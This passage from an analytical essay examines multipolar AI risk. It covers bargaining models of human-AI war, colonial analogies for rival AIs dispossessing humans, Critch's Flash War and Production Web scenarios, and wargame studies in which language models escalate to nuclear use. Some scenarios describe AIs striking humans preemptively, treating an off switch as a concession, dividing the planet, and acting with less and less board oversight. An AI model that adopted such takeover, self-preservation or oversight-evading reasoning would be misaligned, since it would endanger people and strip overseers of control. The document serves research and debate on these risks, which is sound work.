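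Wei Dai objects that AIs able to merge wouldn't need such rules. The objection is weaker here because AIs that pursue separate goals still need protection from each other. But they could agree on laws that protect AIs and not humans. By then, humans may have little to trade except the land and capital they already own, and a stronger party may prefer to take those.

Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to test the hope for peace. Two sides want shares of a fixed pot of resources. Side A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each side expects to get 0.4 of the original pot from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Such a deal always exists if the two sides agree on the odds and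 trust each other to keep it.

Humans and AIs may disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose humans think they have a 90% chance, while the AIs put their own chance at 60%. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, humans expect to get 72% of the original total by fighting, and the AIs expect 48%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no peaceful split could give both sides what they expect from war. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because it is hard to infer an AI's chances in a war from its test scores, and because some people will refuse to believe that AIs could win.

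Growing AI power is a harder problem, since it can cause a war even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. The resources at stake are worth 1 each year, but a war now would reduce that to 0.8 in both years, all of which would go to the winner. By fighting now, humans can expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they make peace, the AIs could offer them the full 1 this year. But next year the AIs will be strong enough to demand a new deal, and they will never need to give humans more than 0.28. Peace therefore gives humans 1.28 at best, so they do better by attacking now. The AIs would willingly promise them more next year, but humans have no reason to believe that promise.

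Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming a more dangerous enemy later. The AIs can also see the attack coming and strike first. Totschnig (2025) argues in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* that researchers have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate humans because it sees them as a threat to its existence. Some compromises would make matters worse because the side that concedes would be weaker in the next negotiation, as when an AI agrees to have an off switch or humans let it improve itself.

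The AIs wouldn't need a government or a common plan for this to happen. Goldstein compares some possible conflicts to civil wars, with loosely organised AIs fighting as guerrillas inside human states. The model applies best while AIs and humans are fairly evenly matched, because an AI vastly stronger than humans would have no need to bargain with them.

Having several AIs could make an AI's promises to humans more credible, if the others would punish it for breaking them. But the others are also growing more powerful, and they could take the humans' share instead of defending it. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights so that they have more to gain from peace, and limiting how fast their abilities grow. Gradual changes in power are less dangerous than sudden ones because the two sides can adjust their bargain as power shifts. Companies and governments competing to build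 better AIs would have to agree to such a limit. Some AIs might support it, since the slow learner in the timing model also wants developers to stop building its rivals.

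## The comparison with rival colonial powers and native peoples

European powers fought each other for centuries and still took most of the Americas, Africa and Australia from the people who lived there. Several writers on AI use this history to argue that rivalry among AIs may not save humans. They compare AIs to the European powers and humans to the native peoples.

Kokotajlo made the comparison in 2019, in a comment on Dai's post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He was arguing against Hanson's hope that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protected humans. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American who similarly reasoned that Europeans must have some law that stops them from destroying each other, so his people could register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo thought this would have been a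 disastrous mistake, because European powers that were constantly at war with each other still managed to divide up other continents more or less peacefully.

He used the comparison again in 2022, in a discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, and added a reason to expect humans to lose out. If several AIs and the humans ally against one AI and defeat it, the winners then have to decide whom to turn on next. Since the AIs keep getting stronger, humans contribute less and less to any alliance. Eventually they become a liability, because an AI at war might fight better if it didn't have to avoid killing them.

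### Conquerors with native allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) examined the conquests of Mexico, Peru and the main ports of the Indian Ocean in the early 1500s. He mainly argued that a small force can conquer a huge region with only a modest advantage in technology, a point more relevant to a takeover by a single AI. But the conquerors were also fighting each other. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru.

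Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other. He thinks part of the answer is the Spaniards' experience of diplomacy and conquest. For the rest, he says only that they were presumably united in the ways that mattered, which is close to circular.

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. When he attacked the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 99% of his army was native. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo concluded that a military takeover is a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. With AI, this might look like a war between groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up ruling it.

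Cortés's allies had their own reasons for joining him. The city of Tlaxcala wanted the Spaniards' help in getting rid of the Aztecs. Spain later broke its treaties and took control of its allies too, although the Tlaxcalans got better treatment than most.

Native leaders elsewhere made similar choices. ZNetwork's *Contest or Conquest* describes how English settlers in New England joined native rivals of the Pequots, a powerful people there, in a war against them in the 1630s. The war may have killed two thirds of the Pequots. In 1757, the commander of the Bengal ruler's army conspired with the British East India Company to replace the ruler. Eight years later, the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

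In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander described how this pattern played out under colonialism. A leader who is losing a civil war offers the British a foothold in return for military help, and the other side has to make a deal with the French to keep up. After enough of these deals, the whole country belongs to Europeans. Everyone can see it happening, but they can't coordinate well enough to stop it. Alexander thinks the United States and China might put AIs into important jobs for the same reason, and put off the question of whether the AIs are aligned.

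This is the most convincing part of the comparison because it assumes only that humans are rivals and that AIs are useful to them. The AIs don't have to cooperate or plan anything.

### Partition, encroachment and imperial war

The different ways Europeans took land correspond to different AI cases. Misaligned AIs acting together resemble colonial powers agreeing on a partition. In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands along a line through the Atlantic. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Even powers that didn't trust each other preferred dividing other people's land to fighting over it. But these deals bound only those who made them. England and France ignored the Tordesillas line, and an AI left out of a deal might likewise look for human allies.

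Misaligned AIs acting separately resemble the settlers, traders and companies who encroached on native land, each for their own gain and often in defiance of their governments. In 1763 Britain banned settlement west of the Appalachian Mountains, but settlers went there anyway. A native nation that drove out one group of settlers still had to deal with the next, just as humans who defeat one misaligned AI would still have to deal with the others.

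Wars between empires resemble the aligned case, with soldiers in the role of the AIs. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63), the British and French armies broadly did what their governments wanted, and Britain won Canada. Native peoples, who were not the principals of either army, lost the most in North America. Unlike in the other two parallels, the principals of the winning agents did well. The war shows that obedient agents can ruin third parties, but not that a war between their principals would be a catastrophe for humanity as a whole.

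Native peoples had little reason to care whether the agents they faced were obedient. Cortés defied his governor, while the British general who took Montreal in 1760 followed orders, but both helped to end native control of the land.

### When rivalry protected native peoples

Rivalry between Europeans sometimes helped native peoples. The best-known example is the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now upstate New York. According to the Canadian Museum of History, more than thirty nations attended a peace conference in Montreal in 1701, where the Haudenosaunee agreed to remain neutral. American Heritage's *The Real First World War and the Making of America* describes this neutrality as a new form of power, because it let the Haudenosaunee play Britain and France off against each other. By the 1730s about half a dozen native groups were doing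 this, and no European power could gain a decisive advantage. World History Commons' *Analyzing Treaties between the Iroquois Confederacy and the English Colonies* says the Haudenosaunee also used this tactic in treaty councils to keep colonists east of the Appalachians.

*Iroquoia*, a history of Haudenosaunee life, gives an example of this power in practice. Forty-seven traders complained in 1754 that men from the Mohawk and Oneida, two of the six nations, had boarded their boats and taken rum and other goods. The Oneidas had also driven off colonists who offered to carry the traders' cargo overland at lower rates. The colonial authorities never raised the complaints with either nation. But the Haudenosaunee also suffered from being caught between two empires. Both empires built forts on Haudenosaunee land, and passing armies trampled crops and drove away deer.

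The Haudenosaunee then helped to end the rivalry that protected them. In 1759 they joined the British, which allowed Britain to capture Fort Niagara, and the next year Haudenosaunee diplomats persuaded France's last native allies to make peace. France gave up its territory on the mainland in 1763. Times Higher Education's *Ensuring natives got the rum deal* describes how, after winning locally, Britain stopped giving official presents, restricted trade and failed to hold back settlers. Several native nations rose up, and Britain restored the presents. But American Heritage explains that by 1764 native leaders knew they couldn't keep fighting once their gunpowder ran out, because no rival empire was left to supply more.

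This fits Kokotajlo's argument about alliances quite well. Native peoples were valuable partners while France was the enemy, but they became targets after France left.

A weaker party has this kind of leverage only while it can decide which of the stronger ones wins. If two rivals have strengths *a* and *b*, a third party of strength *h* can tip the balance when

*h* > |*a* − *b*|

Suppose the rivals have strengths of 50 and 45, and a third party with a strength of 10 can decide the contest between them. If the weaker rival leaves, as France did, the third party faces the stronger one alone. But the third party can also lose its leverage while both rivals remain. If each rival becomes ten times as strong, the gap between them grows from 5 to 50, and a strength of 10 can no longer decide the contest. Humans are more likely to lose their leverage over AIs in this second way. These numbers are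 invented, and real alliances depend on more than total strength, but the example shows why having several AIs might protect humans only for a while.

In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) describes a similar condition further west, around the Great Lakes, where the French and the people he calls Algonquians developed shared customs for trading, settling disputes and making alliances. They did so because, for a long time, whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". White thinks this arrangement required a rough balance of power, with each side needing something the other had. It collapsed when native peoples could no longer force whites to compromise.

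His account runs to 1815, so native peoples did not lose all their leverage in 1763. The American Revolution gave some of them a new rivalry to exploit. The Choctaws, who had played France off against Britain, could now do the same with Britain and Spain. But the war also split the Haudenosaunee, whose member nations fought on both sides, according to the Museum of the American Revolution's *Indigenous Continent*. It is hard for a divided people to play rivals off against each other, so humans, who are also divided, may find it hard to do this with rival AIs.

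Other historians doubt how much power native peoples had in these arrangements. White reports that Gilles Havard sees French mediation between native groups mainly as a way of manipulating them. White replies that the practice was largely native in origin and took French officials a great deal of time and money. If Havard is right, a weaker party can think it is balancing two powers while one of them is manipulating it. That would be a serious problem for humans dealing with AIs more persuasive than they are.

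Pekka Hämäläinen, a historian at Oxford, gives native peoples more credit. The American Scholar's *Power of the Peoples* summarises his book *Indigenous Continent* as arguing that most of North America remained under native control until after the Civil War of the 1860s. The Comanches dominated the southern Plains from about 1750 to 1875, and for most of that time there was no neighbouring French empire. So European rivalry can't have been the only thing that protected native peoples. Distance, numbers and military skill also mattered, and humans may not keep any of these advantages over AIs.

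### Why dispossession stopped short of total

Native Americans lost, but they still have some land and the same civil rights as other citizens. Alexander gives three reasons why Europeans didn't take everything.

One is moral restraint. Enough Europeans eventually took the natives' side, or were squeamish about genocide, that the colonists stopped at displacing most of them. Alexander is unsure whether this would carry over to misaligned AIs, which might not value human autonomy or mind killing people.

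Another reason is that native peoples, although they would lose a war against everyone else, could do enough damage to make their remaining resources not worth taking. Hämäläinen's work supports this. He regards the 19th-century reservations as a sign of American weakness, because the government was spending nearly $150,000 a day fighting the Plains tribes and couldn't defeat them. Alexander expects the threat of such damage to protect humans at first, but only until AIs control the economy and perhaps the military. AIs would then have a greater advantage than the Europeans ever had.

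The third reason is mutual protection. If the American government tried to strip Native Americans of their rights today, other minorities might resist for fear of being next. Alexander calls this the wild card. Europeans included native peoples in some of their coalitions but not others. AIs might find humans so obviously different from themselves that they could agree to kill all humans without any AI worrying about its own rights. But some AIs might be aligned, or value humans a little, and argue for giving them legal protection.

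As with property rights, AIs could agree on rules that protect only each other, much as Europeans had laws of war that they often did not apply outside Europe.

Alexander also imagines AIs that become richer than humans but keep something like the existing legal system, so humans end up in roughly the position of Native Americans today. He reports that Kokotajlo gave this about a 5% chance of working.

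### Where the comparison breaks down

The most common objection is disease. Smallpox and other epidemics killed a large share of the population of the Americas, so native peoples might have lost even to a united and less aggressive Europe, or might have held out if they had stayed healthy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, that it killed his allies as well, and that the Portuguese took their ports without an epidemic. He also argues that even after losing 90% of their strength, the Aztecs would have been far stronger than Cortés on paper. His critics answer that a society that has lost 90% of its people can barely function.

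Kokotajlo has the better argument about 1521, but he accepts that disease mattered much more later, when native populations had become too small to compete with arriving settlers. That weakens the comparison, because epidemics are a large part of why native peoples lost their land in the long run despite rivalry among Europeans.

Humans also build and train AIs, whereas native peoples had no part in making Europeans. In the 2022 exchange, Kokotajlo said that AIs would gang up on humans as humans had ganged up on horses. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out serving particular horses.

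Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs so high that nobody can land without permission. The islanders' religion forbids them to understand European ideas, though they may use European tools. From 1500 the islanders bring in European servants, craftsmen and managers. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though every European arrived on their terms.

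The story gives good reason to doubt that starting out as a servant guarantees obedience. But developers have at least some influence over what AIs want, while the Atlanteans can't choose what the Europeans want. Kokotajlo agrees that this is a huge advantage if people solve alignment or limit what AIs can do. Hanson's objection is therefore a better reason to think that AIs might not be misaligned than to think that misaligned AIs would leave humans alone.

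Humans also start out in control of the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AIs need. Native nations, by contrast, depended on Europeans for gunpowder. Humans could cut off an AI's electricity without help from a rival AI, and they can monitor many of the messages that AIs send each other. This should give humans more leverage than the Haudenosaunee had, at least until AIs can run the infrastructure themselves. Humans may shorten that period by handing over control early to keep up with each other.

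The speed of change makes the comparison less reassuring. Alexander expects any such struggle between AIs and humans to fit into three or four years, while the colonisation of North America took about three centuries. The Haudenosaunee kept their position between Britain and France for about 60 years, a fifth of that time, which is equivalent to seven to ten months on Alexander's timescale. Some societies had long enough to catch up. Japan, for example, adopted Western industry and weapons within a few decades and kept its independence. But humans could not catch up with much more intelligent AIs by studying their methods.

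## War between powers whose AIs obey them

Suppose two nuclear powers claim the same island. Each government has AIs that design its weapons, plan its campaigns and fly its drones, and all of them do what their government wants and hide nothing. The dispute becomes a war, and the new weapons kill everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild. This is the most direct way that aligned AIs serving rivals could cause catastrophe.

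Such a war can happen even if neither government wants it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments of 1962 were roughly "aligned" with human values, since both would have seen nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and both would probably have preferred complete surrender to a full nuclear exchange. They still came close to nuclear war. The Center thinks a similar standoff between AI systems could lead to a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, and far worse if weapons have advanced by then. The difference matters because people might eventually recover from a nuclear war.

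### Why rational governments fight

Because war is destructive, some peaceful division should usually leave both sides better off than fighting would, as in Goldstein's model. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one: each side has private information and a motive to lie about it, the sides can't make their promises binding, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Goldstein applied the first two to humans and AIs. In this scenario, both sides are human governments, and their capable AI advisers could make each problem better or worse.

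A government knows its own strength better than its rival does, but it can't convince the rival just by saying it is strong, because a weak government would say the same. The rival therefore has to guess. Suppose country A is making a final offer to country B over territory worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A would win 80% of the time if B is weak and 40% of the time if B is strong. A weak B will accept an offer of 10, while a strong B will fight for anything less than 50. If A offers 50, it avoids war and keeps the other 50. If it offers only 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak, but when B is strong it gets a war worth only 30 to it. On average, A does better with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that B is weak is more than one in three.

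A now has an AI adviser that studies satellite images and intercepted messages and judges whether B is weak or strong. The table shows the chance of war if A's initial estimate is accurate.

| A's adviser | A starts out 70% sure that B is weak | A starts out 30% sure that B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 30% | 14% |
| Right 95% of the time | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Always right | 0% | 0% |

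A nearly perfect adviser makes a reckless government much safer. But a fairly good one can lead a cautious government into a war it would otherwise have avoided, by making it confident enough to make the low offer. A still gains on average by following the advice, so an adviser that cared only about A's interests would be right to recommend the gamble. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that better information can raise the risk of war when it is still imperfect.

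AI could also give governments more to hide. A cyberattack works only while the target doesn't know about the flaw it exploits, so a government can't prove that it has such a weapon without losing it. In principle, an AI inspector could examine both sides' secrets and report only how a war would probably go, but both governments would have to trust whoever built the inspector.

Making promises binding is probably a harder problem. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war as one danger of a race. If governments believe that AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else, each has a reason to attack before a rival gets it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. The faster AI shifts the balance of power, the less governments can rely on promises made today. A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem, because neither side can trust the other to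 wait.

AIs could monitor data centres and weapons factories for treaty violations. But obedience limits how much an AI can promise on its government's behalf. An intent-aligned AI may sincerely agree to a treaty, then break it when its government changes its mind and orders it to. To make the promise binding, the government would have to build an AI that refused such an order, and let its rival verify that the AI would refuse. Dai saw a related problem in mergers between AIs, where human control over one AI makes it a less reliable partner for another.

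Fearon thought indivisible stakes were the least convincing of his three explanations. Even if two countries can't split a holy city, one can usually compensate the other, or they can take turns. AI advisers should be good at finding such arrangements. A decisive strategic advantage is harder to share, because two rivals can't both have one over each other. They could build the most powerful system together, which the Center on Long-Term Risk tends to favour, since a single system has no rival to bargain with. But each would need to trust the other not to build a second system in secret, so this plan also depends on whether they can make binding promises.

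### Different ideas of a fair deal

Two governments could have no secrets from each other, make only binding promises, and still fail to agree, because many deals would be better for both than war and they may favor different ones. Suppose one deal is worth 10 to government A and 4 to government B, a second is worth 6 to each, and war is worth 1 to each. A's AI has learned to prefer the deal with the largest total, and B's AI has learned to prefer equal shares. If neither AI accepts the other's deal, the governments go to war and get 1 each.

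An AI can have good reason to refuse an offer that is better than war. If it accepts every such offer, others can exploit it, so training may favour AIs that reject offers they consider unfair. When two AIs have different rules for what is fair, greater intelligence may not help them agree, because neither rule is a mistake. They could negotiate over which rule to use, but the rule determines who gets more, so they would face the same disagreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar problem in which two AIs that start from different but reasonable assumptions might see the same evidence and disagree about whether a threat is a bluff.

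AIs are more likely to fail to reach agreement when rivals develop them separately. AIs that train together score badly when they fail to agree, so they tend to learn compatible habits, but the AIs of two hostile countries may never have interacted. People's bargaining habits also differ between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Average offers are usually 42 to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Some evidence also suggests that people cooperate less with people from other cultures, but the Center considers this weak evidence for its argument because ordinary distrust of strangers could explain it.

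Differences between AIs that might stop misaligned ones from colluding could also make it harder for obedient ones to settle a dispute. Affonso found that different companies' models varied widely in how willing they were to cooperate. The Center suggests that developers agree on compatible training before they can tell which idea of fairness would benefit them. Developers could also test their AIs against each other before releasing them.

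If an intent-aligned AI thought an offer of 4 was unfair, it would presumably ask the president before rejecting it, and the president would probably accept the offer rather than start a nuclear war. The danger is much greater if the AI has already made a commitment on its government's behalf, or if events move too quickly for it to ask.

### Flash War

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes two versions of a story in which two countries develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. In the first, each country sets its system to respond to an apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second, people watch the system's output, under public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. One system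 malfunctions and gives them false information, and the resulting war again kills everyone.

The faulty system is incompetent rather than misaligned, like the AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price. Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make such a war less likely. But he thinks that deterring threats with threats, distrust between the countries, and the lack of any way to back down are just as much causes as the faulty detection. He calls this an agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to reach the same result whether a person or a machine carries out each step.

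The two versions may not be equally dangerous, though. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose two countries each have a system with a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm that would lead to war if nobody caught it. Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 63% if people catch none of these alarms and about 10% if they catch nine out of ten.

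That protection depends on people being free to doubt the machine. In Critch's second version, they lose most of this freedom, because a threat is a weaker deterrent if an officer might refuse to carry it out. AI could reduce it further by leaving people less time to decide, or by being right so often that nobody questions it.

Critch thinks a fast war may be more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, because a slow war would give people more chances to make peace. But he thinks a slow war could cause extinction too, and imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds deadlier and deadlier robots to hunt the other's citizens, until nobody is left on either side.

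### Would honest advisers prevent it?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to Critch's stories in a 2021 discussion of them. He mainly disputed that economic competition could make humans lose control of aligned AIs, but his argument also applies to war. If a government's AI is aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, it will warn the country's leaders that they and everyone they govern are likely to die. Leaders have invaded small countries for much less serious reasons, so they should be willing to act on that warning.

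Shulman also thought there were few enough great powers for them to reach an agreement. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers could give up a good deal of speed for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else. He thought their position was more like avoiding nuclear war, which they have managed so far, than fighting climate change, where each country would like the others to pay. He added that this could change if AI let small countries or companies match the superpowers' weapons before the superpowers could stop them.

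Another participant replied with a version of Flash War in which the AIs are honest. Leaders hand most military decisions to AIs, wrongly believing that the AIs are excellent at making them. The AIs are trying to help but are poor at bargaining, and they commit their countries to retaliating massively against even the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, either the war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it or they decide that the AIs are still their best hope of winning. In both cases, the AIs fight until civilisation can't recover.

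Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. An AI good enough to control nuclear weapons without leaders' direction should also be good at estimating the chance that the weapons will be used. Bargaining could still fail and lead to a war that destroys both sides, but on average such a war shouldn't come as a surprise.

The other participant was less confident. Leaders might see that an AI is better than people at many things and assume it is also better at this one. Competition could push them to use it before testing it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even leaders who could take back control might not want to during a war.

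Shulman has the stronger argument about complete delegation, but an accurate warning may not be enough to prevent a war. Suppose an adviser correctly says that standing firm in a crisis carries a 10% risk of a catastrophic war. A leader might accept that risk to avoid a humiliating retreat. If leaders did so in seven separate crises, the chance of at least one such war would be more than half, even though every leader had been accurately advised. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

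Researchers could help settle the disagreement by asking AIs to predict how conflicts with other AIs will develop, then comparing the forecasts with what happens. Shulman's argument gets stronger if AIs that plan campaigns well also predict escalation well, while the honest version of Flash War becomes easier to believe if they predict it poorly. It would also help to know how much authority armed forces give their AIs, and whether commanders in exercises overrule an AI that is confidently wrong.

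### Language models in wargames

Some of this evidence comes from wargames. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also behaved aggressively.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the two opposing models predicted each other's move, announced their intentions, and then chose their actions simultaneously. Their actions didn't have to match their announcements. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

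At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a much larger attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
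| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

There were three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated moves that GPT-5.2 had meant to be more limited. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats mostly failed, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

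GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games. A government that had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged it, which supports the worry that leaders may trust systems they haven't tested properly.

The forecasts are the most relevant result for Shulman's argument, because they suggest that an AI adviser could honestly tell a president that an enemy was bluffing and be wrong. The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before a major escalation. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted that it would avoid nuclear weapons and mobilise its conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear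 strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

Payne's games probably exaggerate the danger from real AI advisers. The models were playing leaders in a contest with a winner, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again, so they escalated partly because they were playing a role. No real lives were at stake. An AI that plays a ruthless leader in a game may still give cautious advice to a real one.

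*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the wording and the country the models were advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

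These rates are much lower than Payne's, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. A model in Payne's games had many turns to escalate against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. Even a small chance of recommending a nuclear threat at each decision could add up over a long crisis.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between attempts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. A government with enough time could ask the same question many times and treat disagreement as a warning. Because the benchmark has no correct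 answers, it can't show whether a nuclear threat was bad advice or whether the model could have predicted what would happen next.

None of these models is among the most capable in late 2026, so the studies don't show how the best current models would advise a government. They do give some reason to doubt that general ability automatically brings good judgment in a crisis.

### Human control of military decisions

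Governments say they don't intend to give AIs complete control. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's more general account, in which Xi says the countries should work together to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement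 would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Taken literally, Bessent's rule would forbid the first version of Flash War but allow the second, in which people follow their instructions to retaliate. The rule would do more good if it guaranteed those people enough time and independent information to reject a false alarm. Each country would also want to check that the other was obeying the rule, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program approved an attack.

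An earlier agreement deals more directly with malfunctions. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If an American system wrongly reported a Chinese attack, Beijing could use such a channel to deny it. Washington would then have to decide whether to believe the denial, since a government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it too.

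## Whether competition can make aligned AIs act like misaligned ones

Rival principals might also do lasting harm without going to war. If companies compete hard enough, people could gradually lose control of the economy even if each company's AI does roughly what its owners ask. Critch describes how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which also contains the Flash War story.

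### The Production Web

The first version begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also supervise staff for them and settle arguments between employees. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, so they trade more and more with each other. Some supply materials, land or electricity, and others have robots that can build almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside their network, which Critch calls the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers at most of these companies.

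At first people benefit because goods are very cheap. Antitrust cases depend mainly on harm to consumers, so nobody can make one against the companies. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies to save time, which leaves regulators with few records to examine. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs, and their factories are too well defended to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans die.

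Critch then changes who does what, but the story ends the same way each time. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs too or lose influence.

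Critch explains this by treating competition as a control loop. Like the standoff in Flash War, it is an agent-agnostic process, meaning that it doesn't depend on which agent plays which part, and Critch calls it robust because it survives disturbances. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Talking the whole group out of going may even be easier than talking one person out of it. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might change little, because a competitor would take its place. Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

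A fourth version takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software, and people use it to set up automated organisations that arrange deals for a commission. By day 150, the organisations have agreements with almost every major company. They build free houses and farms, then persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet into sectors to avoid a war. Few of the organisations' owners would have asked for any of this, and dividing the planet looks more like misaligned AIs acting together than aligned AIs serving rivals. The slower versions are a better test of whether competition alone can make aligned AIs act like misaligned ones.

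### The dispute over the automated chief executive

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AIs in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they didn't serve their own users and owners. Christiano agreed, and asked why a company would maximise production if its AI was trying to benefit the shareholders. An aligned company would also automate everything and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders would decide what to do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen were running out, they would presumably want to spend some on those. An aligned chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading.

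Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the meetings are slowing the company down, and tells the AI to act without them more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop, partly because antitrust law makes agreements between competitors difficult.

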